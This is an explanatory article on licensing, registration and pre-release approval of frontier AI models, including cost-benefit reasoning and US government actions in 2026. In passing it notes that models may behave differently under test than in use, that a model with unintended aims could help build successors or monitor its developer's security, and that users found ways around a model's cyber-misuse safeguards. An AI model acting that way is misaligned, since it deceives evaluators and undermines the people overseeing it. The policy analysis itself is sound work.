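# Licensing and permitting of AI development, and how simplifying the rules affects safety oversight

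## What a license is, and how it differs from registration, reporting and certification

Licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a developer must get permission from a public authority before building, using or selling an AI system. Governments already license nuclear reactors, vaccines, new aircraft designs and the export of sensitive technology, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have called for something similar for the most capable AI models. Many AI rules require only that the developer register its model, report to an agency, or check its own product against a list of legal requirements. When a government simplifies its rules, it often drops one of these requirements or replaces it with a lighter one. This leaves an oversight gap if the old requirement provided a check or safety information that nothing else supplies.

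Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up once training ends. They usually fit in one file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Laws and bills often identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that this is a rough proxy for danger, since OpenAI's small o1-mini model of 2024 beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

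Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model on Monday. Its engineers want to start using the model on the company's own software on Tuesday, and the company plans to offer it to the public on Friday. What it must do that week depends heavily on whether the rules require a license, registration, reporting or certification. These requirements differ in whether the company may go ahead if the authority has not responded, who judges the model, what evidence they use, and whether the authority can withdraw its permission.

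### Licenses and permits

A license is permission from an authority without which an activity is illegal. It can carry conditions, and the authority can withdraw it. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives edition), which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, counts permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and even statutory exemptions as licenses. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises those agencies on procedure, defines a permit by its function. Under its Recommendation 2015-4, a permit is any decision, reviewable by a court, in which an agency with statutory authority and some discretion allows what the law would otherwise prohibit. A narrower sense of "permit" is more useful for AI. In that sense, a permit is a license tied to a place or a physical installation, such as a data center or a gas turbine.

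Licenses differ in how closely the authority reviews an activity before allowing it. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes a scale from specific to general permits. With a specific permit, the activity stays illegal until the agency has gathered facts about one applicant, negotiated terms and issued a decision. With a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone in the category may proceed until the agency withdraws the approval. Under some general permits, the applicant files a notice of intent describing what it is about to do and may start unless the agency moves to stop it. Other permits combine features of both types. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) describes wetlands permits that the US Army Corps of Engineers issues for whole categories of work, and some of these still require the builder to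 submit detailed plans and wait for explicit approval.

The strictest form of AI licensing under discussion is approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types, defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. A firm that gets no answer from the regulator has to wait. Approval would rarely come within four days, since reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the company and the regulator would agree during training on a list of requirements and on experiments to test each one. The company would then run those experiments, which would probably take many weeks.

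Certification is an examiner's statement that a product meets a standard. An FAA type certificate is also a license, because the manufacturer may not produce and sell the design without it. A certificate that no law requires mainly helps its holder market the product.

### Registration, notification and conformity assessment

Registration, or filing, means entering details of a company, model or service on an official list. In principle, nobody judges the entry. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare registration to checking a box that lets the government know who is doing what and respond when something goes wrong. The proposals they reviewed for registering AI models mostly ask for the model's design, size, training process and training data, and would ban the use of unregistered models. A company could submit such a form the day before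 it releases a model.

Some schemes called registration work like licenses. US pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it. Whether the company must wait for an answer is a better test than the name. The European Union's Services Directive, which limits when member states may demand permission from service businesses, counts a rule as an authorization scheme if it requires a business to wait for an acknowledgement of receipt before starting work, or to appear in a register.

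Entries can also be wrong or missing. Guha and colleagues cite the US register of clinical trials, where almost 55% of a sample of trials broke federal reporting rules. Fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

Notification means telling an authority about something, with no duty to wait for an answer. The notice may go out before a release or, as with accident reports, after the event. The authority hasn't granted permission, so it has none to withdraw. If officials object to what they read, they need some other legal power to act.

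In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, calls the outside examiners notified bodies. The term means that a national authority has vetted the examiner and put its name forward, and does not refer to notification by developers. If the maker does the assessment itself, no outsider has to see the evidence before the product goes on sale.

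Before any of these duties comes into play, the developer decides for itself whether a rule applies to its system, a step called self-classification. If it concludes that its model falls below a threshold or outside a risk category, it files nothing, and the authority may never learn of the model.

### Silence, waivers and informal permission

Deemed approval lets an applicant go ahead if the authority misses its deadline. The European Union's Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) makes this the default for the businesses it covers. The authority may extend the deadline once for a complex case, if it gives reasons, and governments may depart from the rule where an overriding public interest justifies it. The deadline needs to give the agency enough time to review an application. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to deny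 a new drug, and Congress raised that to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Under an ordinary license a slow agency delays the applicant, whereas under deemed approval the public may get a product that nobody at the agency has examined.

A waiver excuses a named applicant from a rule for a set time. An exemption written into law covers everyone who fits the description, and Biber and Ruhl note that an agency cannot bring a single exempt project back under the rules. An agency can do this with a waiver, at least by declining to renew it. Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a product under an agreed plan, sometimes include waivers.

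A de facto license exists where no law requires permission but developers wait for it anyway, because they expect the government to stop them otherwise. It has neither the statutory basis nor the court-reviewable decision that ACUS looks for in a permit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a formal license for AI models could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech or exceed the agency's authority. Courts may never review an informal arrangement on these grounds, which suits the government and leaves a company that objects with little to appeal.

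For the invented company, the week would go as follows.

| Instrument | What the company must do before Friday | What the authority knows on Friday | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| License (specific) | Submit test results and wait for a decision | The results, plus answers to its own questions | Refuse, attach conditions, later suspend or revoke |
| General permit with notice | Send a short notice and meet the permit's standing terms | Who is about to release what | Halt the release if it reacts in time |
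| Registration | Complete the form | That the model exists, who made it, and unchecked details | Penalize a missing or false entry |
| Notification | Send the notice, or nothing yet if the duty falls after release | Whatever the notice contains | Ask questions; use other powers to intervene |
| Conformity assessment by the company | Test the model against the legal requirements and document the result | Possibly nothing | Demand the documents later and, if the law allows, order the model off the market |
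| Conformity assessment by an outside body | Obtain that body's certificate | Possibly only that a certificate exists | The same, and also act against a careless examiner |
| Deemed approval, deadline on Thursday | Have applied well before Monday, then wait out the deadline | Everything in the application, read or unread | Refuse until Thursday; after that, revoke |
| Waiver | Confirm that the waiver covers this model and is still in force | What the company disclosed to get the waiver | End the waiver or let it expire |
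| De facto license | Offer the model for testing and wait for a signal | What the company chose to share | Press for delay and threaten to use other powers |

The last column assumes that the company still controls access to the model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, revoking its license can end public access the same day. If it has published the weights, an order to the company can't affect the copies other people hold. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) notes that once a developer uploads a model in full, anyone can download or modify it. The authority's power over such a release is therefore almost entirely limited to the period before publication.

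### What can need a license, and when

A government may require the AI company itself to hold a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on licensing as such, but they would apply frontier rules to companies that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, so that the rules still cover a small but powerful model. The model may need approval, as in *Certified Safe*, or only the finished product that contains it, such as a diagnostic device. A government can also license auditors, the private bodies that examine developers, known in US proposals as independent verification organizations. It can license customers, as some US states license gun owners, so that only vetted people get access to a risky capability. Earlier in the supply chain, an export license covers a particular shipment of chips, and a permit covers the building where the chips run.

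A single AI model can require several licenses. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and then apply for another to release it.

Before training there is no model to test, so an authority can examine only plans, forecasts and security. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator review these before training anyway, partly because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. A rule that starts at release also misses internal use, such as when a company's engineers use an unreleased model to work on their own software. *Certified Safe* lists such unsanctioned internal use as one of the main obstacles to enforcement. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping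 before they reach the market.

Approval before release, as used for medicines and aircraft, covers a model only as it was when approved. Guha and colleagues point out that further training, better prompting and connections to other software can all raise a model's abilities afterwards, so a model that was below a capability threshold at release might cross it a month later. Some rules therefore apply again after a major change. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

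### What an authority gets from a requirement

An authority can get information, the power to stop development, conditions on how the developer behaves, and a record for later investigation. Information is the easiest of these to get. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can pool what applicants tell it to see how widespread a harm is across an industry, whereas it doesn't know who is active under a general permit that requires no notice. Registration gives the agency names for the models. Guha and colleagues explain that an agency needs these to tell when reports of harm from different places concern the same model.

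A license requirement lets the authority stop a release in advance, but under deemed approval that power lasts only until the authority's deadline to decide. The authority can also attach conditions to its approval, so that it doesn't leave everything to the developer. Smith suggests secure facilities, limits on access to the weights, tests at regular intervals during training, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs after release.

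The value of a record may not be obvious until something goes wrong. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a hospital network. Investigators who have the company's file can compare what happened with what the company wrote, see which tests it ran, and find the standard it promised to meet. If the company lied, the false statement may be easier to prove than negligence.

Simplifying the rules can remove one of these benefits and leave others. A government that turns the company's license into a registration keeps a record and some of the information but gives up the power to stop the release. As a rule of thumb, Biber and Ruhl consider a lighter form good enough when the risk of harm is low, both in each instance and in total, and the instances vary little. They recommend specific permits when risk and variation are both high. Frontier models are hard to classify under this rule. Ball and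 Ramakrishnan consider the nature of the models' dangerous properties still unclear and disputed, and Guha and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring catastrophic risk, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about which instrument fits.

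## The argument for requiring permission before release, and the objections to each premise

The best-known calls for licensing AI date from 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Microsoft's president soon said much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the argument at length in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted licenses only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not handle, and they did not think the models of 2023 needed them.

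Together with older economic work on accidents, their reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some models can cause harm that nobody can undo after release.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Tests can detect the danger in time.
4. A public authority can run those tests, or judge them, competently.
5. Therefore a developer should need permission before it releases such a model.

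The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if developers paid for all the harm they caused, they would already have good reason to hold back dangerous models. If tests could not detect dangerous models, a license requirement would delay every release without preventing the dangerous ones.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways a release could go irreversibly wrong. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although researchers dispute this, so a company may release a dangerous model without knowing it. Users also find ways around safeguards. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Copies of models also leak. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week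 users had posted them on several websites.

Guha and colleagues doubt that language models add much to the risk of biological weapons, one of the most feared risks of AI. They discuss a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and gave practical advice, but Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They also recall that news of a synthetic organism in 2010 set off fears about amateur biologists that did not come true. If the danger really comes from poorly regulated laboratories, licensing AI models regulates the wrong thing.

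Supporters of licensing accept the comparison with Wikipedia as a fair test. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model raises the risk well above what people could do without it. By that measure the premise has become much stronger since 2024, at least for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. No encyclopedia offers anything similar. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but they can't reverse the thefts and outages that attackers cause in the meantime.

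### Who pays for the harm

The main alternative to requiring permission before release is liability, under which companies release what they like but must pay if someone gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between the two should depend on whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

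Liability works well when the company can pay. In the model in Shavell (2008), *Liability for accidents*, a company spends x on care, r(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. A company that must pay for all the harm chooses x to minimize x + r(x)h, which is also the total cost to society. If the company's assets A are smaller than h, it can lose only A, so it minimizes x + r(x)A and takes too little care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this case. In law, a "judgment proof" defendant is one who can't pay the full judgment.

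Suppose a safeguard costs 2 billion dollars and cuts the chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls by 3 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company with 50 billion dollars in assets can pay no more than that in damages, so the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only 0.75 billion. If the company considers only its own costs, it will not buy the safeguard.

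This problem is worse when harm is hard to trace. If victims can identify the responsible model in only one case in four, courts would have to award four times the harm to keep the same incentive, which would exceed the company's assets by even more. Courts usually ask only whether the defendant was negligent, and Shavell notes that some choices, including how much research and development a company does, are hard to include in that standard. A developer that takes reasonable care with each model therefore owes no damages for the harm that still occurs, however many models it builds.

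This doesn't prove that a license is the right remedy. Liability can cost less than regulation, because courts and lawyers get involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. It also draws on what victims know. A government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to cover a disaster, or fine them for unsafe practices before anything goes wrong. Regulators also make mistakes. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risk and some injurers escape suit or can't pay. So the premise supports some regulation in addition to lawsuits, but the case for a license in particular depends on the harm being irreversible as well as too large to pay for.

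Later events have done little to close the gap in liability. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have let the state seek damages for AI disasters, and the state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish and follow safety plans.

### Whether tests find the danger in time

Crash tests are useful because engineers know how cars crash. General-purpose AI models are harder to test because, as Guha and colleagues point out, developers don't design them for one task, so an examiner can't list their uses and test each one. Anderljung and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible. Users found that they could improve a model's answers by telling it to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's release, one user found a string of letters that made it malfunction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that some of a model's abilities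 become apparent only after a million people have used it. A model may also behave differently under test than in use.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether drug approval could be a template for regulating frontier models. They found a weak fit in several respects. The "product" is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and many parties besides the developer affect how a model is used. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

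A license doesn't have to depend on one test, though. Under the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, an inconclusive result could lead to a guarded release, with limits on who receives the weights and close monitoring for perhaps a year. The developer would repeat a light version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. This answers much of Amodei's point for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but it does little for published weights, because the developer can't recall them after a bad result in the third month.

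Testing became harder in one respect after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that models of this type do better on many tasks when given more computing time to think about a question. A tester with a small budget may therefore miss what the same model can do for a user who spends more. Early detection is still possible, as the danger from Mythos was discovered before general release. No law required Anthropic to get permission, but it held the model back anyway. The episode doesn't show whether a less cautious company would have looked as hard or acted on what it found.

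### Whether officials can judge the evidence

In January 2024 Smith observed that most people who understood machine learning worked in companies and universities, and that the federal government lacked this expertise. A licensing agency would need it to write criteria, review applications, look for unlicensed models and decide when to revoke a license. Guha and colleagues add that a single new agency would struggle to use existing regulators' knowledge without duplicating their work. Its caseload might also grow quickly as powerful models became cheaper to build. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes their argument, estimates that the preparations alone would take months, if not years. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval before release a sound policy but warn that US administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI.

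An agency without enough skill is also easier to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. If officials depend on a developer to explain its own model, they will tend to see the risks as the developer does. To guard against capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before former officials may work for companies they regulated, rotation of posts, independent experts, and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the US has five to ten frontier developers. An agency could get to know so few companies well, but it would also hire from them and lose staff to them.

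The skills gap has since narrowed. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The claim that the government cannot examine a frontier model at all is no longer plausible. But refusing a license would be harder for officials than testing by agreement, because they would have to decide how much danger is too much and defend that decision against a company that knows the model better and may lose billions.

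Lawmakers could leave the testing to private examiners, but they have not agreed on this either. California and New York both removed mandatory outside evaluation from their frontier AI bills before passing them, while Illinois kept it.

### Protection for established companies

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that restricting advanced AI to licensed companies benefits only the incumbents. Unlike a new company, a large one can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products. Guha and colleagues cite the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market is about $1.1 billion and competition is limited. The companies that publicly supported licensing in 2023 were among those best able to afford it.

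Less competition can make AI less safe. Guha and colleagues argue that open access helps outsiders find faults, much as it has helped people find security holes in software. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government offices relied on one AI system, a single successful attack on it could disrupt much of the economy, even if the model had no dangerous abilities.

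The usual reply is to license only the most expensive projects. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars, and projected that it would reach a billion by 2027 if the trend held. A few weeks of tests would cost little by comparison and would hardly decide who can compete. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidizing compliance for smaller developers.

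A generous exemption for small companies can reduce safety, because the next dangerous model may come from one of them. OpenAI was relatively obscure before ChatGPT. A government that lowers the threshold for requiring permission will miss fewer dangerous models but burden more newcomers.

The evidence on this objection is still indirect because the frontier AI laws that US states had passed by June 2026 did not require a license. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the ones that became law largely followed existing industry practice. Large developers can evidently shape the rules even without a license to protect them.

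### Open-weight and foreign models

A licensing requirement constrains only the developers that the authority can enforce it against. Guha and colleagues note that the designs of many advanced systems are public, that anyone can get the software and data to train a model, and that developers abroad would be hard to stop even if allied countries adopted similar rules.

Competitors have often caught up fast. According to Anderljung and colleagues, DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and an outside group reproduced DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 in about two years. Later events strengthened the objection. By July 2025, ten months after OpenAI's o1 came out, practically every other frontier company had copied its approach, including DeepSeek in China. A US agency that refused o1 a license would probably have delayed the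 spread of this kind of model by months.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about incumbents, because a license that developers can easily evade will not shield large companies from competition. Both objections can hold only if the license burdens newcomers who obey the law while others ignore it. That could happen if domestic startups had to wait for approval while foreign developers published weights for anyone to download.

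Even so, a delay of some months can be useful. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it. The delay helps only if someone uses the time. If an agency holds up a model that can find thousands of flaws but tells no one who could repair them, it has mostly postponed the problem.

### Danger before release, and licenses for companies

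A license to release does not cover internal use, which can also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and another in which a model with unintended aims helps build its successors or monitors the company's computer security. Spies could also steal an algorithm and use it to train powerful models elsewhere, with no release for anyone to approve.

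One remedy is a second license, for development. Anderljung and colleagues would make it conditional on protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They point to similar rules in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. A license for development would also slow down AI safety research, and officials would have less information for their decision than they would at release. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, when those abilities may still be changing.

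Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating whole companies based on their spending. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its failings can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the safety of a developer's models similarly depends on the developer's security, staff and continuous monitoring. Approving each product individually makes more sense for drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

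A spending trigger has practical advantages. Legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than changes in how it trains models. The trigger also avoids a problem with rules that apply only once a developer has found a dangerous property in its model, which give the developer a reason not to look. It also covers internal use and systems made of many small models working together.

Company supervision is weakest against dangerous models that are cheap to develop. A developer that spends 200 million dollars a year on copying others' methods would fall outside the rules. Company-wide licenses could also be hard to enforce. To punish one reckless release, the authority might have to revoke the license for everything the company does, and officials would hesitate to shut down a service on which much of the economy relies. Company supervision therefore deals better with theft and internal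 use than with the decision to publish a particular set of weights. To regulate that decision, an authority would still need some power over the individual model.

### When a check before release is worth its cost

The premises and objections can be combined in a rough cost test. Requiring permission pays when

p × q × H > C

Here p is the chance that a model is dangerous, and q is the chance that the test detects the danger if it exists. H is the harm that only a check before release can prevent. C is the cost of testing, delay and wrong refusals.

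The figures in this example are invented. One frontier model in 50 is dangerous, so p is 2%, and H is 200 billion dollars. Testing costs 0.1 billion dollars per model, and an eight-week delay costs 0.4 billion. The test also fails 5% of safe models. Each wrong refusal deprives the public of 10 billion dollars in benefits, which adds an average of about 0.5 billion per model. C is therefore about 1 billion dollars per model.

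| Chance that the test catches the danger (q) | Expected harm averted per model | Cost per model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars | Pays |
| 50% | 2 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars | Pays |
| 25% | 1 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars | Breaks even |
| 10% | 0.4 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars | Does not pay |

The break-even point is q = C / (p × H), or 25% here. If q is lower, the license does more harm than good, even though the danger is unchanged.

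A stricter test can reduce the net benefit. Suppose the agency raises q from 50% to 80% by refusing every doubtful case, and the share of safe models it wrongly refuses rises from 5% to 25%. The harm averted rises to 3.2 billion dollars, but C rises to almost 3 billion, so the net benefit per model falls from about 1 billion to about 0.25 billion.

If only one in 500 ordinary models is dangerous, p × H is $0.4 billion, and even a perfect test costs more than it saves. This calculation supports limiting licenses to the riskiest models. Rival models have a similar effect because they lower H. If an equally dangerous foreign model will appear in six months, and 80% of the harm would then happen anyway, H falls to $40 billion and the check costs more than it saves at any q.

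How much an agency adds also depends on developers' own tests. If a company would catch and hold back 60% of dangerous models on its own, and the agency would catch half of the rest, the agency would raise the share caught by only 20 percentage points. That would avert $0.8 billion of expected harm, less than the full cost of $1 billion, though the agency could save money by reusing the company's tests. The same agency would add far more if the developer were careless.

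By this formula, even a test with a q of 1% is worth its cost to someone who fears a catastrophe of about $20 trillion. But the formula leaves out some effects. Developers may build safer models if they know that someone will check, which is a benefit even if the agency never refuses anyone. A poor test can also do harm, because customers and officials may trust the approval and drop other precautions. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow outside tests can create this kind of false assurance.

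The same calculation applies to reforms that speed up a review. Cutting the delay from eight weeks to two would save 0.3 billion dollars per model in this example. If the shorter review lowers q from 50% to 30%, expected harm rises by 0.8 billion dollars. The faster procedure produces a net benefit only if q falls by less than 7.5 percentage points.

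## Government approval of AI models without a licensing law: the United States in 2026

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 90 minutes' notice, and later that month OpenAI delayed a model's general launch until officials agreed to it. These events are evidence of a de facto license only if developers waited because they expected the government to stop them otherwise. That motive is harder to establish than the waiting itself, since a developer may have its own reasons to cooperate.

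### Executive Order 14409

The White House nearly adopted a voluntary review system for AI models in May, but President Trump pulled the draft order shortly before the signing ceremony. Lawfare describes a fear that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and give China the lead in AI. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Just Security compared the two texts and found that the revision cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandate.

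The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

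Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order has no deadline for public release, although some press reports described the process as a 30-day review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on September 1. The government could have access from August 2. The public might get the model on September 2, or might never get it if the developer and the government agree to keep it among the partners. The order does not define a trusted partner and has no procedure for what to do if officials find a serious danger on day 29.

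Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A standard closing clause adds that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order expands national security oversight but stops short of formal licensing. It also warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or 30 days were too short to find the risks.

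### The letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as essentially its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

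In a letter to Anthropic on June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. The license requirement formally applied only to foreigners, but in practice it also cut off Americans' access.

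The letter gave no specific reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic considered the finding minor and found the same level of capability in other public models. It complied, but argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. The free-market R Street Institute similarly argued that because all software has flaws that need repair, a government that can shut down a model over any flaw can shut down every model.

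The government may still have had a good reason. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the letter may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though it may also have been misguided or disproportionate. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. A delay for that purpose can be sensible even if the safeguard failure was small. Since the government has published neither the letter nor its evidence, outsiders can't judge which explanation is right.

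The reported legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules on exports for military-intelligence use, according to the National Law Review. The act lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that a particular activity needs a license. Just Security notes that Commerce had often sent these "is-informed" letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used export law in a comparable way to cut off access to an AI model.

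A second letter on June 26 exempted "certain trusted partners". Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1 with additional safeguards. In July, Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26. At the government's request, it instead offered a limited preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government toward general availability. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress collects these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The National Law Review adds that OpenAI reportedly gave the government approval rights over certain customers.

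No public order required any of this, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet, so officials had to decide case by case. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based" and blamed the government's failure to hire experts and prepare.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on July 31 but decided not to publish it. On August 4 they briefed invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for the records, summarizes the press reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if their advanced capabilities could threaten national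 security. Apparently it defines neither term clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the 30-day review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company restricts its own employees' use.

The framework exempts models with published weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any restriction on open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they might include open models later. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* found that some in the industry expected uninvited companies to stay out because secrecy left them knowing too little about the terms.

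Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced few documents but some useful clues. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first release, in September, as 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 further records but had to supply an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes. One record is the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government withheld these partly because the names came from confidential customer lists. So a company apparently submits a list of customers, and officials tell it which ones may have the model early.

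The government has changed its reasons for keeping the framework secret. In August an unnamed White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified but that this was no reason to publicize it. In October the government argued that unauthorized disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security. The index points only to a draft executive order from May for the framework's legal authority, and the government withheld that draft too. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered and the role of foreign governments as unknown.

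### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. It argues that the executive branch sets the standards for a frontier model, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have it. In its view, these steps together amount to a license, though none does alone, because what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

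Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described the framework to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". The framework's voluntary nature supports this view, since a developer can legally decline to take part and anyone can publish an open model without a review. The June letter rested on a separate statute, and Commerce dropped its demands within three weeks.

Companies may also cooperate because they benefit. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers gain from a process that brands them as trusted and helps keep competitors out. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. If OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 to gain such an advantage, the delay was a business decision and the definition of a de facto license does not apply.

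| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a legal duty to get permission? | Yes, for foreign users, if the letter was lawful | None made public | None |
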